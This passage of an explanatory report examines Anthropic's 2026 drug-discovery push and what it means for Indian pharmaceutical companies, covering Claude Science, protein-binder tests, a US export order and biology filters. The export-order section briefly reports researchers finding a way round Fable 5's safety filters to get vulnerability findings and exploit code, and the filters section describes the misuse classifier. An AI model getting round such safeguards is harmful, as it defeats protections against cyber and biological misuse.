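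Anthropic's later statements support both a commercial and a scientific motive for the purchase. In its October prospectus, Anthropic counts nine of the ten largest drug groups among the companies it works with, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that AI will "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". A company trying to sell shares has reason to describe a large market and a noble purpose, but what Anthropic wrote fits its purchase of Coefficient six months earlier and the biology laboratory it had set up by September, which Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) describes. Outside experts also think drug discovery could open lucrative business for the company, according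 to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026).

Anthropic's rivals were also moving into life sciences. PharmaVoice reported that in early 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, and Amazon's cloud computing business introduced a platform called Bio Discovery. Roche announced an "AI factory" with Nvidia. Nvidia and the American drug company Eli Lilly agreed to set up a joint AI laboratory with $1 billion of funding over five years. Lilly also signed a deal worth up to $2.75 billion with Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company that uses AI to design drugs.

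The sums in these deals aren't directly comparable. Anthropic paid $400 million in stock upfront for Coefficient. The Nvidia–Lilly figure is a budget for five years of joint work. Most of Insilico's $2.75 billion is in milestone payments, which Lilly owes only if a drug passes agreed stages, so Lilly may end up paying a small part of it. OpenAI and Amazon were selling tools, and their launches had no comparable price. Anthropic's purchase stands out because it acquired the research team outright, while drug companies have mostly preferred partnerships they can end if the results are disappointing.

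Insilico also produced one of the results that encouraged this investment. Its researchers reported finding a hit against the protein CDK20 in 30 days, using the company's chemistry software and a protein structure predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold model. That is very fast, but a hit is still far from a drug candidate. IntuitionLabs found no drug discovered solely by AI that had won FDA approval by the end of 2025.

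In March 2026 the US health department told its employees to stop using Claude, as President Donald Trump tried to exclude Anthropic from federal work. The FDA, which belongs to that department, had built Elsa, its tool for speeding up drug reviews, on Claude. Fierce Biotech suggested that the ban might affect those reviews, but reported no actual delay. Indian companies apply to the FDA for approval of their generics, so slower reviews could have affected them sooner than the Coefficient deal did.

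### Mint's question

Mint published its explainer on 8 April 2026. No Indian company was a party to the Coefficient purchase or to the large deals that preceded it, so the newspaper was asking about an indirect effect. *Mint Explainer*, an article on the careers site Career Ahead, reuses Mint's headline and gives a version of the argument. It does not mark which statements come from Mint, so it is safest to treat them all as Career Ahead's own. The statements are quite general, mostly about the global drug industry, and the article assumes that Indian companies will follow.

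Its central claim is that AI will make research faster and cheaper and bring drugs to market sooner. This is plausible for the steps before human trials. An Indian company with its own discovery programme, such as Zydus or Glenmark, could benefit directly. A generic maker would have to wait until the patents on the new drugs expired.

The largest number in the article is an estimate that generative AI could add $60 billion to $110 billion a year, which Career Ahead attributes to McKinsey and applies to the pharmaceutical industry as a whole. It can't be a forecast for India alone, because the upper figure is twice the Indian industry's annual sales at home and abroad. If India received 3% of the gain, in line with its share of world drug exports by value, it would receive roughly $2–3 billion a year. Even that may be too high, because gains from discovering drugs go first to the companies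 that own them, and Indian companies own few. The estimate is also only of potential gains, and McKinsey itself had reported two months earlier that most companies had yet to see generative AI add materially to their profits.

Career Ahead's evidence that drug companies have already adopted AI comes from abroad. Moderna and Pfizer use AI in internal operations, and Eli Lilly has explored using it to design drugs and write trial documents. All three earn most of their revenue from medicines still under patent. The Indian examples in coverage of the deal, Biocon's procurement and Sun Pharma's hopes for quicker trials, did not depend on anything Coefficient was building.

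The article also argues that companies everywhere must invest in AI, by building up their own expertise or by buying startups, and that takeovers will increase. The price Anthropic paid for Coefficient supports the prediction about takeovers, at least for teams with rare experience. It is weaker support for the advice, because an Indian company that wants help with planning or documents can subscribe to a model without acquiring the team that built it, and Dr. Reddy's got its factory tools working by retraining its existing staff.

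Career Ahead also expects faster development to lower prices and widen access to medicines. But a company with a patent doesn't have to pass on its savings, and the price of a new drug depends more on what patients, insurers and governments will pay than on what the research cost. Prices do fall once generics arrive, as they did for decades without AI.

The careers site's remaining claim is that drug companies will need more people with skills in AI and data analysis. The shortage of AI talent that EY found in India is consistent with this. The Coefficient deal is weak evidence for a hiring boom, since it involved a handful of specialists in New York.

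The article does not mention contract research, although Syngene, Sai Life Sciences and Aragen sell foreign clients laboratory work related to the decisions Coefficient wanted to automate. A client that uses AI to choose its experiments might order fewer from companies in Hyderabad or Bengaluru, or it might have more molecules worth making and order more.

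## June to September 2026: Anthropic starts its own drug research

On 30 June 2026, about three months after it bought Coefficient, Anthropic held an event in San Francisco for drug company executives and scientists. It released Claude Science, an app for research, and announced that it would look for drugs itself. Until then it had sold Claude to drug companies and left the research to them. By mid-September it had published laboratory tests of proteins that Claude had designed and confirmed that it ran a biology laboratory.

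Anthropic's sales pitch had also changed. Zubair Jandali, who leads sales to healthcare and life sciences companies, told the audience that Anthropic had claimed in January that Claude could help with drug research, and was now claiming that it could "run the work", according to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now rather than just plan*. At the January event, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, had advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials or deal with the FDA without a person involved. Jandali's claim is consistent with that advice only if "the work" means the part of early research done on a computer, which is what Claude Science covers.

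### How Claude Science works

A biologist looking for a drug target normally moves between dozens of databases, each with its own format, and several analysis programs. Claude Science brings them into one app, which Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes in detail. The app runs on the Claude models that Anthropic already sells for other work and did not come with a new biology model.

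The researcher types a question in plain language, and a coordinating agent divides the work among specialist agents for areas such as genetics, protein structure or chemistry. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps and uses other software.) Researchers can add their own specialist agents. The agents search more than 60 databases and tools that Anthropic has already connected, including UniProt for protein sequences, the Protein Data Bank for protein structures and ChEMBL for compounds and their effects. They also read papers, write and run code, and use outside models that predict a protein's shape.

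A reviewing agent then checks the output for wrong citations, numbers with no traceable source and charts that do not match their code, and corrects the errors it finds. Each chart comes with its code and the full conversation history, so a scientist can repeat the analysis months later. The reviewing agent is also Claude, which limits the value of the check because a gap in the model's knowledge may mislead both agents.

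The app runs on the laboratory's own computers, and large or sensitive datasets stay there. When a step needs more computing power, the coordinating agent drafts a plan, asks permission, and sends the job to the laboratory's cluster or to rented machines at Modal, a cloud computing company. Only the material needed for each step goes to Claude, but that can include parts of a company's files on confidential molecules.

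Anthropic's examples of early use are favourable. Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that home in on particular tissues, used the app to choose targets for its latest experiments. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, analysed inherited risks of brain cancer in about a tenth of the usual time, and his group checked the results independently. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used to take up to two years to write a long review of the scientific literature. He now has about ten, many of them over 100 pages.

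Anthropic picked these users, and none of them describes comparing the same work with and without the app. The Scientist gives a more mixed account. Claude Science sometimes made mistakes, so researchers had to check its work carefully, and it couldn't read papers behind paywalls. Lecoq still thinks people are better at connecting distant ideas. Francis said early testers had asked for a button that makes the system re-examine its output sceptically, and that accuracy improved noticeably once they had it.

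At the launch, Alexander Tarashansky, who led the development of Claude Science, demonstrated how it could find drug candidates for phenylketonuria without step-by-step guidance. People with this rare inherited disease cannot properly break down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in most protein-rich foods. Biologists identified the gene that causes it decades ago, so the demonstration avoided much of the hardest question in drug discovery, where to intervene. The candidates were also computer-generated, and only laboratory work could show whether any of them worked.

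### The protein-design experiment

On 18 August, Anthropic published stronger evidence from two tests in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). In the smaller test, Claude interpreted a contract laboratory's chemical-analysis files. In the larger one, Claude designed binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, and outside laboratories then made and tested them. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), an Anthropic researcher, gives the full methods in the technical report *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*.

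The designs were small proteins of 50 to 120 amino acids. Anthropic chose 16 targets, most of them well studied. They included TNFα, the inflammation signal that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, and a surface protein of the Nipah virus, which has caused repeated outbreaks in Kerala. One target clumped during testing and gave no usable data, which left 15.

Two models did the work, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers the more capable. Each first produced designs for 14 targets at once in a 48-hour session, with up to $50,000 of computing (12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips). Mythos Preview then worked on each target separately, with 24 hours and up to $10,000 of computing per target. Opus 4.8 also worked separately on a few difficult targets.

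In every session, Claude read about the target and chose which part of its surface to aim at. It installed publicly available design programs, which generate a protein backbone that might fit against the target and then find a string of amino acids likely to fold into that shape. Other programs predicted how the protein and target would sit together and gave each pairing a confidence score. Claude used the scores to discard weak designs and rework promising ones, then ranked the best 30 for each target. It relied on these specialist tools throughout, and its contribution was to choose, run and combine them, which ordinarily takes an expert days or weeks.

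People did no scientific work during the sessions. The operator approved access requests and restarted sessions that had crashed. But an expert, Shanehsazzadeh, had written a prompt of about 16,000 words beforehand, a third of it on how to design binders and the rest on matters such as budgeting computer time, dividing work among agents and checking results. It was revised after test runs until Claude could work reliably for one or two days. Anthropic has released the prompt along with the designs and the test data, so a laboratory without such an expert can reuse it.

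### How the outside laboratories tested the designs

Adaptyv Bio, in Switzerland, received all 1,320 designs for the 15 targets. It made each protein without living cells, fixed it to a sensor and washed the target over it at five concentrations. Twist Bioscience, in California, received 1,260 of the designs, made them in human cells and ran a similar test. Anthropic paid both laboratories. Neither saw the other's data or knew which model had produced a design.

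The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Anthropic settled the rest with a rule it wrote after the results came in, and Claude applied the rule, ran the statistics and drafted the report. The outcome doesn't depend on this procedure, which would otherwise be a serious weakness. Adaptyv alone counted 336 binders, or 25.5% of the designs, compared with 354 in the combined count.

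| Model and type of session | Designs | Binders | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 390 | 88 | 22.6 |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 390 | 104 | 26.7 |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 450 | 158 | 35.1 |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time (two targets) | 90 | 4 | 4.4 |
| All | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8 |

Anthropic's headline range of 22% to 35% covers the first three rows. The fourth row covers only two hard targets, so it shows little about Opus 4.8 in general. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but it also had 2.8 times as much compute per target, and Shanehsazzadeh does not claim to know which change caused the improvement.

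### How good the result was

Anthropic compares these rates with the 10–15% typical of protein design today, a figure from Proteinbase, a public collection of designs and test results. The comparison is rough, because the hit rate depends heavily on the target. Three targets, TREM2, VEGF-A and IL-7Rα, account for 175 of Claude's 354 binders. On the other twelve, the hit rate was 17%. Comparing that 17% with the Proteinbase average understates Claude's advantage, because the average includes easy targets too. But Claude's advantage on a hard target may be much smaller than its overall advantage.

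Adaptyv has run open design competitions on six of the same targets, which allows a closer comparison. Claude's clearest success was with RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 bound it, compared with 9 of 245 in the competition. Adaptyv also remade the winning entry and tested it next to Claude's best design. Claude's design bound more tightly, filling half the binding sites at a concentration of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for the competition winner.

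Adaptyv concludes that Claude beat the hit rates in all of the company's competitions. Shanehsazzadeh more cautiously finds a clear advantage on four of the six targets. On the other two, the cancer target EGFR and an enzyme called 15-PGDH, the difference could be due to chance. Claude's reading list also included the published results of four of the competitions, which the original entrants did not have. Adaptyv sells laboratory tests to people and AI agents that design proteins, so it has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic.

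No human expert designed binders with the same tools and budget as Claude, so Shanehsazzadeh claims only that Claude can do an expert's job unaided, not that it is better than an expert. A separate automated workflow, which used one of the same design programs, did about as well against TREM2. Nine of its ten designs bound the target, compared with nine or ten of the top ten from each of Claude's three attempts.

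TNFα was a harder test. Several earlier design efforts, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, had reported no binders against it. Twelve of Claude's 150 designs bound, all of them from Opus 4.8, while none of the 60 from Mythos Preview did. Anthropic can't explain why the weaker model succeeded. It may have been luck, since each model ran only once or twice on this target.

Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets, though two of those successes were marginal, with three of 90 designs binding in one case and one of 30 in the other. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, maltose-binding protein, bound. It is a large bacterial protein whose smooth, water-loving surface gives a binder little to hold. A known binder did attach to the protein at Adaptyv, so the test itself was working.

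The confidence scores barely predicted this failure. Designs against the three worst targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, while those against VEGF-A, where 60% of designs bound, had a median of 0.72. The scores were more useful within a single target, and about half of Claude's first-ranked designs bound. But a company would have to make and test the proteins to learn that a whole target had failed.

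The models have since improved. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published a week after the late-August preview of its software for controlling laboratory equipment, reported a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets for a newer model, Mythos 5.1. Outside organisations again did the testing. There were fewer targets than in August, so some of the gain may come from an easier mix. But Mythos 5.1 also produced much tighter binders for three of the competition targets, including 15-PGDH, where the August designs had mostly failed. Anthropic also estimates that its protein designers did parts of their work about ten times faster with Mythos 5, the previous version.

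### What a binder still lacks

The August experiment measured whether the designed proteins bind to their targets. Nobody tested whether they affect the targets' activity, and a protein can bind to the wrong part of its target and leave the target's activity unchanged. Nobody determined the designs' structures experimentally either, so all the images of them bound to their targets are predictions.

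Anthropic calls a tight binder just the first step towards a drug, and only 90 of the 354 met its standard for tight binding. According to Adaptyv, researchers must next turn the protein into a form that drug companies can make reliably and that stays stable in storage. They then test whether binding has the intended effect in living cells, repeat the test in tissue models closer to human biology, and move on to animals. Each step is harder than the one before, and a failure often means going back to design.

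The results help somewhat with the animal stage. Toxicity tests in mice are more informative if the drug also binds the mouse version of its target. Of the 233 binders tested against the mouse version, 130 bound it, but most of those were for just two targets. For PD-L1, a common target for cancer drugs, only two of 36 binders also bound the mouse protein, both weakly.

Small proteins of this kind are also an unusual type of medicine. Most drugs are either antibodies, which are much larger than these proteins, or small chemical molecules, the kind Indian generic makers produce. The experiment tested neither, but Anthropic says it is extending the work to all types of drug.

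Adaptyv estimates that anyone could now run a similar project in a few weeks for a couple of thousand dollars. Anthropic allowed more in its own tests, about $3,600 of computing per target in the large sessions and $10,000 in the separate ones, not counting the cost of Claude or a laboratory. These amounts are tiny next to the $11.8 million that US government researchers estimate for the discovery and preclinical work on one candidate. Most of that money pays for work done after a binder is found, so making binders almost free would not by itself make candidates cheap.

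### Drug programmes for neglected diseases

At the June event, Kauderer-Abrams and Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, announced that the company would run its own drug programmes for neglected diseases. These diseases attract little commercial research because treatments would earn too little. Anthropic planned to do the preclinical work. In September, Reuters reported that it was still unclear which diseases Anthropic was working on and what progress it had made, and that the company had not taken on human trials.

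A "neglected" disease could be a rare inherited disorder, such as phenylketonuria, or an infection of poorer countries, such as tuberculosis. Reuters reports that Anthropic has spoken of treatments for rare diseases, which suggests the first kind. A tuberculosis programme would be of more direct use in India, which has more cases than any other country.

Kauderer-Abrams gave a practical reason for the programmes. According to Thairath Online, Anthropic believes it has to do drug research itself to build tools that really speed it up. The choice of diseases also avoids competing directly with the companies that buy those tools. Buntz is sceptical and argues that Anthropic is trying to look like a drug developer to its customers. Reuters' sources describe a larger ambition, and one said Anthropic wanted to make progress on neglected diseases before its staff and the public lost faith that AI's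 benefits justified its dangers. These motives are compatible, and they would all lead to the same preclinical work.

They would lead to different decisions later. Kauderer-Abrams did not say what Anthropic would do with a promising candidate. A small biotechnology company would normally sell or license it to a larger one, but a neglected disease is by definition one that larger companies don't want to pay for. On the US government averages, taking one drug through all three phases of trials costs about $117 million. Anthropic could afford to pay this itself, or it could look for a charity or a government to pay. The programmes can't turn a candidate into a medicine until someone funds the trials.

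At the event, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, said new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases Big Pharma*. Doubling the success rate would matter more than the faster protein design Anthropic has demonstrated, because a company would need only half as many candidates for each approved drug.

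Neither number follows from what Claude has done so far. By US government figures, discovery and preclinical work together take 2.6 years, so saving four or five years would also require shorter trials. The longer estimates of laboratory time leave more room for such a saving. Raising the success rate by improving safety alone would be harder still, because drugs fail in Phase 2 mostly for lack of effect. Narasimhan also has an interest in Anthropic's success. *The Briefing* (2026), Anthropic's web page for the event, lists him as a member of the company's board, with a note that his views are his own.

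Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded about timing. In a discussion on stage, he responded to the chemist Derek Lowe, a well-known sceptic of AI in drug research. Lowe has long argued that technology executives are wrong to expect biology to speed up as computer chips did, because engineers designed chips and understand them, while living things evolved and have no design documents to consult. Amodei basically agreed that biology was much messier, but said AI is a general technology for making sense of such complexity. He added that he could not be confident it would succeed.

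Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led much of the research behind Novo Nordisk's drug Ozempic, expected AI to improve the odds by helping researchers understand why they had picked a target. She thought people would be listening to Lowe for probably another ten years.

### The laboratory in California

On 18 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had built a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Two people familiar with the matter described the lab, and Kauderer-Abrams confirmed it in an interview. Anthropic did some experiments in its own facilities, where it could do some things much faster, and gave others to outside partners where that was efficient. Kauderer-Abrams called this arrangement typical of a biotechnology company.

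A spokesperson later told Reuters that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, and declined to say more. Anthropic may be developing its neglected-disease drugs there alongside other work, or it may be developing them elsewhere. One job advertisement was for an expert in analysing proteins and nucleic acids, a skill used in drug discovery but also in much other biology.

Automation is one likely purpose. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic wanted to see how far Claude could direct robots through experiments with little human help. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) describes the Model Hardware Standard, which the company had launched in August as a common way for AI agents to operate equipment such as microscopes, robotic arms and machines that measure out liquids. Kauderer-Abrams said automated laboratory work was in its "very early innings",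 and the spokesperson said human oversight remained essential for safety.

A laboratory of its own would also let Anthropic go beyond the single round of design in the August experiment, which ended once the testers had measured Claude's designs. Adaptyv describes the next stage as a loop, in which an agent receives the results, works out what went wrong and designs a better batch. Chemists already improve hits this way. If Claude could do the same, it would cover much more of early research than a single round does, and each round would need new physical tests.

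Anthropic sends some of those tests to other companies and may send more if its programmes grow. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters the aim was to operate "at the largest possible scale", and another advertisement sought a leader to expand purchasing and operations. The partners named in the August report are in Switzerland and California. An Indian contract company could compete for such work, particularly for making many chemical compounds, but neither Reuters' account nor Anthropic's August publications mention an Indian supplier.

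Anthropic's own research also creates a problem with the large drug companies that use its tools, including Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. Reuters' sources said these customers might worry about what Anthropic could learn from their competing work. Keeping to diseases that those companies ignore reduces the conflict, but any advance in general methods, such as a better way to design antibodies, would be just as useful in a commercial programme.

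### What can be traced to Coefficient

Anthropic confirmed the Coefficient purchase to Reuters, which reports that the deal will help Anthropic build tools for drug development. Samuel Stanton, one of Coefficient's two scientific founders, lists Anthropic as a current employer on LinkedIn, according to BioSpace. IntuitionLabs says the other, Nathan Frey, leads drug discovery and development research at Anthropic. If that is right, Coefficient's people have a central role in the new programmes.

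The link to the published results is much weaker. Shanehsazzadeh's report thanks Nathan Frey, among others, for reviewing the work, which could mean anything from one careful reading to months of advice. Claude used design programs from other research groups, and the report's list of them does not include LOBSTER or Cortex, the founders' earlier projects. Anthropic also had its own protein designers and life sciences group.

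There is therefore no documented case of Coefficient's technology producing a binder, a drug candidate or a feature of Claude Science. This is not surprising so soon after the purchase, and Coefficient's stated aim was to plan drug programmes, which the August experiment did not test. But the experiment isn't evidence of what Anthropic got for the $400 million.

### OpenAI, Google and the position in December

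OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind specifically for biological reasoning and released it in April, according to *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help speed up drug* (Poltorak, 2026). Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. Claude Science, which followed two months later, instead gives a general model access to specialist tools. The August results show that this approach can work for designing proteins, but not that it works better than OpenAI's, because nobody gave GPT-Rosalind the same targets.

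Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been in drug discovery for longer than Anthropic. In 2026, Google researchers described Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that proposes and refines research ideas, in *Nature*. Alphabet's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is further along than Anthropic, which has just started, since it designs drugs that it intends to test in human trials. It has worked towards a first trial for years, and in January it postponed its target to the end of 2026.

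Isomorphic's new deadline falls this month. Anthropic has set no public date for a trial of its own. Its most recent support for outside researchers was smaller. It offered up to 50 Claude Science projects as much as $30,000 each in credits, with an early focus on biology and medicine. The projects are due to finish on 1 December.

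## June to December 2026: on what terms Indian companies can use the strongest models

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, the model behind its best protein designs, and only a set of organisations in the United States could use it. Indian drug companies could buy Anthropic's other models, but safety filters kept the newest of these from doing drug research and passed such requests to a model less capable in biology. In June, a US government order had also cut off all access by Indian companies to Anthropic's two newest models for almost three weeks.

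### The June export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the version on general sale, had strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Three days later the US government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic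 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

The order was a response to a software security problem, not a biological one. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters that made it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger, reporting that several weaker models found the same weaknesses in the company's own tests. These included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download. If those results are right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get elsewhere.

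On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's return and fallout* describes them as government organisations, while Anthropic says only that they were US organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, though customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds down the length of the interruption, which was closer to 19 days.

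In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic has also offered the government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials can test them before release.

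The shutdown probably did Indian drug companies very little harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and its filters blocked almost all biology questions. A company that used Claude to draft regulatory files would still have been using an older model. An order that covered the older models would do more damage, especially in factories, which would have to validate another supplier's model before switching to it.

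A future order could also hurt India more than this one did. In June, American customers lost access too, which gave Anthropic and the government a strong reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, tells companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of people who use their AI. If such checks become routine, Anthropic could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. That would affect Indian companies and Indian staff at foreign drug companies' offices in Bengaluru and Hyderabad.

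### The filters on biology

The limits on biology have lasted much longer than the export order and matter more for drug research. Anthropic imposed them itself because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help they could not find elsewhere.

The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for protected topics in requests and answers. When it finds one, Fable 5 hands the request to Claude Opus 5, which knows less biology. On 7 August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these handovers by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the benefit went to people with medical or educational questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was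 not yet usable for professional drug development.

The line is hard to draw more precisely because medical research and weapons research can look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse. Indian makers of live vaccines routinely grow the organisms they want to protect people from, so many of their technical questions would resemble the ones the filter is meant to catch. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic has already blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

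For a generic maker, the filter is mostly a nuisance. Forecasting demand, writing code and drafting an application fall largely outside the protected topics, though deciding whether an impurity in a tablet is harmful counts as toxicology. A contract research company is more exposed, because designing variants of a client's molecule counts as molecular design. The few Indian companies that look for new drugs are also more exposed.

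How much Indian companies lose by using Opus instead of Fable depends on the task. In September, Anthropic published results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks done on a computer. With its filters on, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a difference within the margin of error, so a scientist lost little by using Opus. The gap is wider for the next models. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's web page for its most capable biology model, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.6% and Opus 5.5 a score of 58.7%. An Indian researcher whose work doesn't trigger the filter can therefore gain a lot from Fable 5.2, while one who designs molecules has to rely on Opus.

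The models are closer on protein design itself. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on Anthropic's test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, and the earlier Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. (These are probably not laboratory hit rates, since nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs bound their targets in the laboratory.) Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, did better than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to Americans in September. But Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. For an Indian company that designs proteins, looser safeguards on Opus may be worth nearly as much as access to Mythos.

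### The programme for vetted scientists

Anthropic offers both through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet (a smaller and cheaper Claude model) with more permissive biology filters. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. At that time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, though Anthropic was discussing with the government how to include foreign ones.

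By late November Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2. Its page refers to "vetted organizations", without the September restriction to the United States, but does not name the countries that qualify, so an Indian company can't tell whether it would be accepted. Anthropic had admitted foreign partners before the June order, when it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. But those partners were defending software, and the government may be more cautious about biology.

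A company accepted to use Mythos 5.2, the restricted model, would pay less for it than it had paid for the public model, Fable 5.1, in September, so price is not the obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, while Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 at its launch. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme. Applicants have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe what they want to do, according to *Trusted access for biology research*. Describing the work is harder for a contract research company than for a drug maker with its own programme, because the contractor works on whatever its clients send, and a client may not want anyone to know which target it has chosen. The contractor would have to either describe its work in general terms, which OpenAI might not accept, or ask each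 client for permission to say more.

Indian universities have easier terms for the ordinary models. Under Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms*, a standard seat is free and a premium seat is $15 a month during a promotional period. Only the heads of research groups at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes can apply, so drug companies and their contractors have to pay the normal price. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. When Anthropic announced these offers in late August, they did not exempt researchers from the biology filters, and most biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models.

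### Buying Claude in India

Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, two months before the Coefficient deal became public. A local office makes it easier for an Indian company to negotiate a contract or get technical help, but it offers no protection against an export order. The June directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so Anthropic's Indian employees in Bengaluru would have lost access along with their customers.

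Many companies prefer to use Claude through a cloud provider they already have. Amazon, which sells access to Claude, has data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad, and processing data there can help a company that has promised to keep patients' records in India. But the company has to check the settings for each model, because Amazon can also route requests to other countries when it has spare capacity there. Local processing would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because customers were not allowed to use the model, even in an Indian data centre.

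Press reports name only American and European drug companies as Claude customers. Indian drug makers may also use Claude, since a company can subscribe without announcing it. But a large customer can negotiate terms on confidentiality and continuity of service that an ordinary subscriber cannot, and no Indian drug maker is known to have such an agreement.

### Confidential molecules and a supplier that develops drugs

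Anthropic now looks for drugs itself, so customers have to consider what it could learn from their requests. The most obvious risk is that a confidential molecule is used to train a model and later influences an answer to someone else. Anthropic's standard commercial terms forbid the company from training models on business customers' content. These terms apply to companies that buy access for their staff, but a chemist who pastes a structure into a personal account may not have the same protection.

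A supplier that promises not to train on a customer's data can still keep a copy. Anthropic stores what customers send to Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. A company that gained access to the best model for designing drugs would therefore have to leave its most sensitive requests on Anthropic's systems for a month.

Anthropic has developed a way round this, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer's data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated checks scan it for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff review anything suspicious. Anthropic announced in September that it would introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing any of their data can keep those terms when they use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's page mentions no such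 exception for life scientists.

Even if the supplier stores nothing, its model has to process the request. Anthropic could also learn from general patterns of use, such as which steps of a project Claude handles badly, and improve its methods for every customer and for its own programmes. Software companies normally do this, but most do not use what they learn to develop drugs. Reuters' sources said customers were worried, but described no case in which Anthropic had misused anyone's data. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting misuse, because two companies working on the same target can arrive at similar molecules independently.

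A contract research company faces stricter limits, because the molecules belong to its clients. Its contracts typically require it to keep each client's structures and results secret, use them only for that client's project, and get consent before sharing them with a third party. Sending a structure to Claude shares it with Anthropic, however briefly, so the contractor will usually need the client's consent first. A client that sees Anthropic as a possible competitor may refuse. If a structure leaked publicly before the client applied for a patent, the client could lose the right to patent it.

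A drug company that has an agreement with Anthropic could let its contractor in Hyderabad work through its account, on terms the drug company has accepted. This would remove most of the confidentiality problem but make the contractor depend on its client for a basic tool. It also might not work for Mythos, if the client's access covers only staff in the United States.

A contractor can also limit what it sends to Claude. Chemists could ask Claude to write a program for analysing test results, try it on a published molecule, and then run it on the client's data without Claude. The data never leaves the building, but Claude can't look at each result and decide what to do next, which is much of what makes an AI agent useful. Claude Science is a compromise, since it sends Claude only the material needed for each step.

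### Models that a company can run itself

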